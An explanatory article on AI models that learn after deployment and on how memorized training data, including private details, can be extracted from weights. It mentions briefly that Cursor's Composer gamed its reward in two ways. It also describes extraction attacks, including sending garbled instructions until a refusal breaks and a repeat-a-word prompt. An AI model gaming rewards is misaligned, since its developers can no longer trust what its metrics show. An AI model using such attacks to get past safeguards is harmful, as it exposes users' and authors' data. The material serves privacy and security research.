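# Model Weights as Data Stores in AI Agents That Learn After Deployment

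## How deployed models learn from their users

Deployment-time learning means updating an AI model's weights from its interactions with users while the model is in service. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs; a large language model has billions of them. When a company trains on what people typed, or on how they reacted to an answer, traces of those exchanges enter the weights, which are then used to answer every other user. In that sense the weights are a data store, though they have no rows, index or delete command.

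The makers of most chatbots in late 2026 collect users' conversations, train a new model partly on them, and release it some months later. A few systems update much faster. The best documented is Composer, a coding agent from the company Cursor, whose developers have described producing new weights from live use in about five hours.

### Weights, checkpoints and notes

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, starts with random weights. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to common requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, a reward signal scores it, and the update makes similar outputs more or less likely according to the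 score, so no example answer is needed. The reward may come from a human rater, a program that checks whether code runs, or something a user did. RL suits learning after deployment because users' actions can supply the reward.

A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. To change a deployed model, the developer swaps in a different checkpoint. Between swaps the model stays the same, because answering a question uses the weights without changing them.

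Frozen models can still appear to remember people. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a survey of the field for general readers, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would a file attachment. Such external memory consists of notes or records kept outside the weights and placed in the model's input when needed. An operator can open a note, see whom it concerns and erase it. A weight update, however, changes a great many numbers slightly at once, and nothing in the weight file marks which part of the change came from whose chat. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, fall between the two, since an operator can keep one per user and remove it.

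Developers have practical reasons to leave the main weights alone. New training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, sometimes abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hostile users could also easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback, according to Transformer. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in early 2026 that once a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore."

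### How often the weights change

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a slow way for models to learn from users. Chats from participating users help future Claude models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. Anthropic keeps those users' data for five years, so one conversation could help train several generations of models, including some trained long after the user wrote it.

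Cursor's cycle takes hours, and it again produces a single set of weights for many customers. Per-user updating instead gives each person a separate copy of the model, or a separate adapter, that changes as that person talks to it. So far this is mostly limited to research. Titans, a related design from Google, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module updates its own weights during use while the core model stays frozen.

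The privacy risk depends on both how quickly the model is updated and who can use the updated weights, and these vary independently. A slow cycle gives the company time to remove personal details and the user time to reconsider, while a five-hour cycle leaves little time for either. If a secret is trained into one person's adapter, the obvious person who could retrieve it is the one who supplied it, but any customer could retrieve it from shared weights.

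### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's own model for its code editor. At a user's request, it reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code. Most of its training happens before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2 and the next version, Composer 2.5, both started from Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

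Learning from live use is an additional step, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out in some detail. Developers normally train coding agents in simulated environments that imitate a programmer's computer. The computer is easy to imitate. The programmer, who interrupts, changes direction and rejects work, is much harder, and a model that simulates users brings in errors of its own. Cursor's answer was to train on real users. It tried the technique first on Tab, the editor's autocomplete feature, and then moved it to Composer. One cycle runs as follows:

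1. The current checkpoint serves customers, and software in the editor translates what they do with its output into data.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and distills them into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of that implied feedback, and applies the change.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through its test suites, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
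5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the next cycle collects data from that one.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor could ship four or five versions of Composer a day. This speed matters because RL works best when the data are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained also produced the outputs. Data from an older version make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that it takes large batches to see progress. Large batches reduce each customer's share of an update but do not cap it.

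A reward carries very little information about a person, and may show only whether an edit stayed in the code. But the update uses that reward to make the text Composer wrote in the session more or less likely, and that text will often contain the customer's function names, file paths and private code. The post gives no measurement of how much of this material the weights retain.

Cursor evaluated the result in an A/B test, giving some users the old version and others the new one. For Composer 1.5, the share of agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes, error bars or starting rates, and it is unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Still, a randomized comparison on live customers is better evidence than a benchmark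 score, and the measures moved in the direction one would expect if the loop works. The gains are modest, and the measures are probably close to what the loop rewards, which Cursor found Composer gaming in two ways that it then corrected.

Cursor expects agents to work for hours between user messages, so the feedback used for training would become rarer but would apply to a complete piece of work. It is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. A model trained on one firm's interactions would draw on far fewer people than one trained on all of Cursor's customers, so each person would have more influence on the weights.

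### Learning from the user's next message

Cursor's loop has to reduce behavior to a reward. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich, describes a method that avoids that step by using the user's next message. It starts from the observation that a model can usually fix its answer after seeing the user's complaint, which means it had the ability but lacked the information. The method trains the model to answer the original request more as it would have if it had already seen the complaint.

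Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and adds a few words of explanation, and the user objects. The training system now takes the model's original answer and computes the probability of each token twice, once given the conversation alone and once with the objection added to the prompt as a hint. The learning signal for a token, its advantage, is the difference of the logarithms:

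advantage = log P(token | conversation, follow-up) − log P(token | conversation)

Both terms also condition on the earlier tokens of the answer. If a token had probability 0.40 without the hint and 0.10 with it, the advantage is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and the update makes that token less likely. The update reinforces tokens that the hint makes more probable. In the example, it makes the superfluous explanation less likely. When the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, as when someone asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the update changes almost nothing.

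The same procedure can also be described as self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher has read the user's follow-up message. The student learns whatever change the message makes to the teacher's probabilities, not the text of the message. Under idealized assumptions about users, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the training signal for a whole answer equals the user's unstated reward for it, minus a normalizing term. The method therefore optimizes for whichever user is giving feedback, and its inventors acknowledge that it cannot by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt at manipulation.

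They tested it on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The main run used a curated subset, WildFeedback, which favors conversations where users complained, corrected or asked for revisions. After dropping those with no follow-up, about 14,000 conversations remained, yielding some 50,000 interactions. A second run used the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the scores were:

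| Benchmark | Before training | After curated chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The abstract of *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that these improvements came "without regressing other capabilities." That holds for the curated run on Qwen3-8B, but training on random chats slightly lowered the model's performance on math and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. A control experiment suggests that the follow-ups carry the useful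 information. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

All of these experiments used logged chats with other companies' models. To test continual learning, the researchers used a second language model to simulate users. One simulated user preferred concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge model chose the adapted Qwen3-4B over the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model's behavior soon reversed too. In a longer run, a single model learned three compatible preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones. A few dozen interactions can therefore change a small model's weights enough to clearly affect its behavior, at least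 when they all come from one consistent user.

### Online Experiential Learning

A company that trains a model usually cannot access the environments where customers use it, and those environments return text, such as error messages, rather than scores. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, addresses this obstacle by proposing a loop with a written intermediate stage.

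In the first half of the loop, the model reads records of its own sessions one at a time and writes down general lessons, adding them to the list from earlier sessions. In the second half, a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the list in its input. The model being trained, the student, sees the same situations without the list, and training moves its output probabilities toward the teacher's. Afterwards, the model behaves without the list roughly as if it had the list in its input. The developer then redeploys the model, collects new sessions and starts again.

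The tests used two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5% of held-out maps unaided. Putting raw session records in the input raised this to 10.9%, but training them into the weights raised it only to 7.8%. With extracted lessons, the model solved 18.2% when they were in the input and 21.4% after they were trained into the weights. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a small grid with holes, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's pass rate rose from 7.3% to 23.8% with its own lessons in the input and to 31.1% once they were in the weights. Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B raised it only to 22.7%, so lessons seem to work best for the model that wrote them. Over repeated rounds, pass rates kept rising, answers shrank to about 70% of their original length, and instruction-following on an unrelated test changed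 little.

The experiments involved no live users, and their three-by-three grid is much simpler than office work. The design still matters for user data because lessons from a session are written as a plain-language list before they are trained into the weights, and a person or a filter could inspect that list first. Dong and colleagues also prompted for generally useful lessons rather than facts about a particular map, which might keep out a customer's name or address. They did not test this, since their games contained no personal information.

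### Where things stand in late 2026

Cursor's Composer remains the clearest public case of a commercial agent that has updated its shared weights from live use within hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Composer 2.5 was still in service on November 5, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) logged a fault in it. SpaceX does not appear to have said publicly whether the five-hour loop still runs.

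The leading general-purpose models stay frozen between releases, as far as their makers' accounts show. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a supplemental training run, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention updates from live use. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper, calls deployed language models "mostly static artifacts." It introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests whether a system can absorb news events, software changes and a user's evolving history. Systems that retrain the weights and systems that look things up both failed in systematic ways, so neither can yet learn dependably from new experience.

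Vendors can use chats for training even when a deployed model's weights are frozen. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which restates vendors' own pages as of December 2, 2026, lists 15 of 27 tools as training on user data by default, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. Microsoft Copilot is not among the 15, and Cursor is listed as depending on the circumstances. However, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes Copilot among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Differences between consumer and business plans may explain part of the disagreement.

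*ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026), a critical account of OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting or files a request through its privacy portal. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or API customers (developers who connect their own software to the model). The account also says that opting out does not affect data already used. Some users complained in September that the setting had switched itself back on, but those reports are anecdotal, and OpenAI says that it respects opt-outs.

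Anthropic says people on its Free, Pro and Max plans can choose whether it trains on their chats, including when they use its coding tool Claude Code from those accounts. The policy doesn't cover its commercial services or API. AI Policy Log nonetheless lists Claude as training by default, which would fit a setting that is on until the user turns it off.

A user who consents to "training" may be allowing a company to fine-tune on the full text of a chat, reduce the chat to a reward, or use it only to improve a filter for harmful content. These uses put very different amounts of the user's data into the weights.

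Six operations matter for data stored in the weights, most of them familiar from ordinary databases. Writing is the training step, which determines what the weights retain of a conversation. Reading means extracting that content by querying the model. Comparing versions means examining two checkpoints to infer what data the developer added or removed between them, and a developer who ships several checkpoints a day gives observers many pairs to compare. Limiting means mathematically bounding how much any one person can change the result of training. Deleting means removing a person's data from weights already trained on it. Tampering means using the product in order to change what it does for everyone else.

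## What weights store and how it can be extracted

Weights store text in the sense that a model can reproduce some passages of its training data when given the right prompt, though a search through the weight file for a customer's name would find nothing. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes getting a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* out of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by prompting it with the book's first few words. Most of the remaining training data cannot be recovered with any known prompt.

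### Does a model contain its training data?

AI companies have generally denied that model weights store copies of training data. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from," and Google told the same office that no copy of the training data is present in the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes both statements in order to dispute them. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) takes a milder version of the companies' position. It says in a footnote that models do not contain "bitwise or code-wise copies" of training data, and that calling an example memorized means only that someone can induce the model to generate a very close copy of it.

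The opposing argument is that memorized content must be in the model's parameters (its weights), because there is "nowhere else it could be." A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the paper with that footnote, made this argument elsewhere with the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. Cooper and colleagues repeat it in their study of books, but reject the slogans on both sides of the copyright lawsuits, in which authors describe models as copying machines and companies describe them as statistical correlations.

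Model weights can store text without containing it letter by letter, as a compressed file does. Anyone with the right program can recover the text from a compressed file, but a model reproduces only some of its training text, often with small errors and often only some of the time. Whether the model therefore counts as a copy under the law is a separate question.

However, a model that reproduces a string has not necessarily stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) points out that a model can print the digits of 2^100 by doing the arithmetic, and that users can prompt a model to print almost any string. A sound test for memorization therefore has to rule out general skill and help from the prompt, as well as luck.

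### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × log2(2,048) = 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers worked out how many bits it would take to write down each string with the model's predictions as an aid:

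bits needed = −log2 P(string)

For example, if a string takes 704 bits to encode without the model, and the model gives it a probability of 2^−100, then it takes only 100 bits to encode with the model, so the model has stored the other 604. Adding up the stored bits over a dataset gives the total memorized. This total rose as the datasets grew, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

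Capacity estimates differ in other setups. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with made-up facts that put capacity at about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a similar test with random data. For LoRA, a common type of adapter, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter on a small Qwen model. At that rate, a per-user adapter with ten million weights could hold at least 2.5 megabytes.

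At 3.6 bits each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so the model could not store all of it even with good compression. But it could still store an individual's private details. A nine-digit account number carries about 30 bits, the capacity of eight or nine weights, and the capacity limit does not show which records are stored.

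The estimate also comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. A model trained on ordinary text uses part of its capacity for general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that once the text exceeded their models' capacity, the models memorized less about individual examples and generalized more.

### What counts as memorized

Researchers use two main definitions of memorization. A passage is *discoverably memorized* if the model completes it correctly when given its true beginning, so the tester needs a copy of the passage. It is *extractably memorized* if an attacker, with or without a copy, can find any prompt that makes the model produce it. The first definition suits developers who audit their own models, while the second is closer to what an outsider can achieve. Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues developed both ideas in a series of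 papers between 2019 and 2023.

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether its output exactly matches the next 50, or about 37 words. A match of that length is very unlikely to be luck. Even if a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, all 50 would be right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Exact matching misses passages with a word or two changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, an open research model.

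### Canaries and exposure

Phone numbers and passwords are much shorter than 50 tokens, so they need a different test. Carlini and colleagues proposed one in 2019 that uses canaries, made-up secrets that a developer places in the training data to see whether anyone could recover them.

Suppose the canary is "My account number is 274918035," with the nine digits chosen at random. After training, the developer computes the probability that the model assigns to this sentence, and does the same for the sentence with every other nine-digit number, or a large sample of them. The developer then ranks the numbers from most to least probable. An attacker who guessed in that order would need as many guesses as the canary's rank. The canary's exposure is:

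exposure = log2(number of candidate secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

There are 10^9 candidates, and log2(10^9) is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, log2(1) is 0 and the exposure is about 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 19.9 bits. If training had left no trace of the canary, its rank would on average be near the middle of the list, where the exposure is about 1 bit.

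Because the developer chose the digits at random, a high exposure almost certainly comes from training. High exposure is weaker evidence of this for ordinary secrets, since an attacker might guess an email address from its owner's name. A company that trains on live use could plant canaries in each batch of user data and measure their exposure before releasing the new weights.

### Prompting with a known beginning

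Prefix prompting is the simplest attack on a single model. The attacker supplies the start of a passage and lets the model continue it. This works best on models without chat training, since they continue any text they are given.

Cooper and colleagues applied it to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability of the next 50 by multiplying their individual probabilities. This takes only one pass through the model, without generating any text. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

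Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 sequences, yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, coverage stayed below 0.4%. An average over the training data is therefore a poor predictor of how much of any one book a model has memorized, and presumably of how much of any one user's data.

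The researchers checked for false alarms by running the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama's training. In the example they describe in detail, every passage stayed below 10^−13 percent, far under their 0.1% cutoff, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

### Repeated sampling

Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one answer per prompt. Chatbots usually sample instead, so the same prompt can give different answers. Hayes and colleagues show an example in which the true continuation had a 16.2% chance of appearing under sampling, but greedy decoding missed it because one correct token was only the second most probable.

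An attacker can take advantage of this by asking again. Let q be the probability that one try produces the secret. The probability that n tries all fail is (1 − q)^n, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To make that at least p, the attacker needs:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 0.001 and p = 0.5, this gives log(0.5) / log(0.999), or about 692.8. A string with a 0.1% chance per try needs about 693 tries for a 50% chance of appearing at least once, and about 2,302 tries for a 90% chance. A script can easily send that many requests unless the operator limits them. The attacker still has to recognize the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, but that is easy if the answer can be checked elsewhere, as a credit card number can.

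Hayes and colleagues compared repeated sampling with greedy decoding on 10,000 examples from the Enron corpus, a large set of company emails that US regulators made public. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and enough sampling extracted 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. As a control, the researchers also tested emails outside the training data. With 500,000 queries per example, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. So most of the extra matches were memorized text that greedy decoding had missed.

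### Attacks on commercial chatbots

Memorized text is harder to extract from commercial chatbots. They are trained to answer rather than continue a text, many refuse to recite books, and some vendors also filter the output.

In a well-known 2023 attack, Nasr and colleagues got around ChatGPT's chat training by asking it, then running GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word, and some of what it produced next was training text. The attackers could not choose which text they got, because the prompt contained nothing from it. They identified memorized passages afterwards by searching a large collection of likely training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

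Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a more targeted method on four commercial models in August and September 2025:

1. They gave the model the opening of a book and asked it to continue the text verbatim.
2. If the model refused, they sent many garbled versions of the instruction, with changed capitals, swapped characters and shuffled words, until one got through.
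3. They then asked the model again and again to continue, without supplying any more of the book.
4. They compared the output with the real book and counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs gave:

| Model | Garbled prompts needed | Share of book extracted | Longest block (words) | Cost of steps 3–4 |
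|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The runs used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the rest of the book may still be in its weights. Most of the experiments extracted 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books. The attack failed at the start on all four models when the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

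These results are strong evidence that commercial models of that generation stored long texts that their safeguards did not reliably protect. They are weaker evidence about private chats, because a famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web and so probably appears many times in the training data, while a particular conversation may appear once.

Filters also work less well for private data. Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty response because it detected text from a copyrighted book. To block private chats the same way, an operator would have to keep some record of them to compare with the output for as long as the model stayed in service.

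### Fine-tuning that brings memorized text back

Chat training can hide memorized text without removing it. Many vendors let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which can expose the text again.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave each model summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 outputs per passage. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. The longest verbatim stretches exceeded 460 words. According to the paper's headline result, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

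In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this percentage is not valid evidence. A word counts as covered if it falls in any run of five words that matches any of the outputs, which together are about 100 times as long as the book. Five-word runs often match by chance. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases, and the method removes a match only if it shares five consecutive words with the prompt. In one of the original paper's comparisons, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, a condition that was supposed to show almost no extraction.

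Cooper accepts that the long stretches are real and that fine-tuning can expose memorized text. A breakdown by length, now included in the paper by Liu and colleagues, largely supports this distinction between long and short stretches. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of the whole book. Cooper also wanted the full procedure repeated on books published after the models' training, to show how high the score goes when memorization is impossible. The paper's added controls compare the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs for those books, so they do not quite measure this.

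Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) provide cleaner evidence for personal data in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They chose 200 Enron employees whose email addresses did not follow the obvious patterns, and asked three models for the addresses. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no email addresses, and asked again. The share of addresses recovered within ten tries rose from 15.5% to 37.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 5.0% to 13.5% for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 0.5% to 5.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

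When the researchers asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, recovery stayed at zero throughout the training run they plot, so the models were not just guessing more freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the time both before and after, so the change did not depend on fewer refusals either. The experiment covers only one kind of personal data from one public collection, but it suggests that a company could make old records easier to extract through an update that contains no personal data, and that tests of ability and refusal would not reveal this.

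### Extracting post-training data

User conversations usually enter a model during post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack that extracts data from that stage. Chat models wrap each conversation in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Developers introduce the template only in post-training, so its markers are closely tied to post-training data.

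The attacker prompts the model with only the opening markers of a conversation, and the model fills in the rest. The researchers repeated this many times and matched each output to the most similar example in the real post-training data, using a program that compares meaning rather than exact wording. The outputs were much closer to the real examples than one would expect if the model had learned only the general style. The method also worked on data from reinforcement learning, even though a reward by itself contains no text to copy.

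This attack requires control over the template, which vendors of closed models do not normally allow. Similarity in meaning is also weaker evidence than an exact match. But an output that paraphrases a private conversation can reveal as much as one that quotes it, and a test for 50 matching tokens would miss the paraphrase.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the training records came from patients of one clinic. In the standard version, the attacker measures the model's prediction error, or loss, on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below some cutoff.

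On large models, using loss to tell whether a record was in the training data is often little better than guessing. One record among trillions of tokens changes the weights only slightly, so training on it usually lowers its loss just a little. Loss differs much more between texts for ordinary reasons, such as a cliché being easy to predict whether or not the model has seen that copy of it. Morris and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on datasets of different sizes and scored the attack on a scale where 0.5 means random guessing. It scored 0.96 with 19 million training sequences, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million. They predict a score of 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model they give as an example was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

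That prediction applies to average records and one simple attack. By the same reasoning, membership inference should work better on a small fine-tuning set, such as a few hours of user feedback. An attacker who can compare two checkpoints also has more information.

A low membership inference score also does not rule out extraction. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that neither risk sets a limit on the other. Membership inference depends on how much training changed a record's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. A model may recite a famous speech half the time whether or not one particular copy was in its training data, so the speech is easy to extract but that copy's membership is undetectable. Conversely, training may raise the probability of a private message from one in 10^15 to one in 10^10. That 100,000-fold increase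 could reveal membership, but the message is still too improbable to obtain by sampling.

### What raises the risk

Repetition makes text easier to extract. Hayes and colleagues confirmed this with phone numbers that appeared at different frequencies in Pythia's training data. They also found that the gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling widened with repetition. Popular books are similarly easier to extract because more copies and quotations of them appear online.

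Larger models memorize more on average. On the Enron emails, the greedy extraction rate rose from 0.76% for Pythia 1B to 3.07% for Pythia 12B. But this does not hold for every text, and at the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Memorization also depends on model design. Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models leaked substantially less personal data than ordinary models in matched tests.

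Rare text is also at risk, because a model can often produce a common phrase from general patterns but can produce an arbitrary password only by storing it. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that, among similar languages, those with less training data tend to show more memorization. User data can be both rare and repeated. For example, the name of an unreleased product may appear nowhere on the web but in hundreds of one customer's sessions.

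Finally, extraction depends on what the attacker already knows. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 25 tokens to as many as 800, they could extract more of the books, though with diminishing returns. A stranger will rarely know how a private conversation began, but a former colleague might. Some beginnings are public. Configuration files for popular software often start with the same lines, so an attacker could type those and see whether the model fills in someone's access key. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a beginning. When Zhang and Mireshghallah asked the retrained DeepSeek-V3.1 to list Enron addresses, it produced 83 real ones.

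## How continued training changes what is memorized

The results of a memorization test apply only to the checkpoint tested. As training continues, the model stops reproducing some passages and starts reproducing others, including some that it did not reproduce in an earlier test. A company that keeps updating its weights would therefore need to keep retesting, using old data as well as the latest batch.

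### Tracking email addresses through training

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tracked when individual email addresses became extractable during fine-tuning. They inserted addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia articles, so that each address occurred exactly once in the training text. After checking that the models did not already produce the addresses, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on these articles and repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

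The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. They prompted the checkpoints with 25,000 random ten-token snippets of web text, collected 256 tokens of output for each, and searched the output for addresses from the training data. The prompts had nothing to do with the addresses, so the test shows what a model might give away to someone who knows nothing about the people concerned. Borkar and colleagues sorted the results into four categories:

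- *Immediate*: the first checkpoint after the model trains on an address produces it.
- *Retained*: a later checkpoint still produces it.
- *Forgotten*: a later checkpoint no longer produces it.
- *Assisted*: the first checkpoint does not produce the address, but a later one does, after the model has trained on other text.

Up to a third of the memorization was assisted. Late in training, assisted memorization was about three times as common as immediate memorization in GPT-2 XL (mean rates of 0.03 and 0.01). It was less prominent in smaller GPT-2 models. The models also kept forgetting addresses, at rates of 12% to 21% depending on the model and dataset, though some forgotten addresses came back at later checkpoints.

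An audit that tests only the newest training data would miss every assisted case. It would also miss addresses that its prompts and sampling method don't elicit. In the same study, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens extracted up to 800 times as many addresses as greedy decoding.

### What brings an old address back

Borkar and colleagues tested whether assisted addresses simply needed more training time to become extractable. For each of four such addresses, they repeated the stretch of training between the point where the model saw the address and the point where it became extractable, using fresh data each of the seven times. On average, the address became extractable in only 35.7% of the reruns, so more training did not guarantee its return, but its return did not depend on one particular batch either.

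Recent training text that resembled an address helped make it extractable. For each checkpoint, the researchers removed the recent text that contained names from the assisted addresses, then retrained. Of the 177 assisted addresses, 167 (94%) stopped being extractable. Some would probably have done so after any change to the data, but in the reruns extraction stopped in only about 64% of cases. The reruns covered just four addresses, so this comparison is rough.

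A simple statistical classifier supported the same conclusion. It distinguished assisted addresses from addresses that shared a first name but did not surface, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 87%. For example, john.mccarthy might surface while john.williams does not. The strongest predictor by far was how many pairs of adjacent tokens the address shared with the most recent training text.

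This kind of overlap is common among a product's users. Coworkers share an email domain, a username format and project names. Training on one employee's sessions could therefore make a colleague's older details extractable, even if the colleague stopped using the product months ago.

### When other people join or leave

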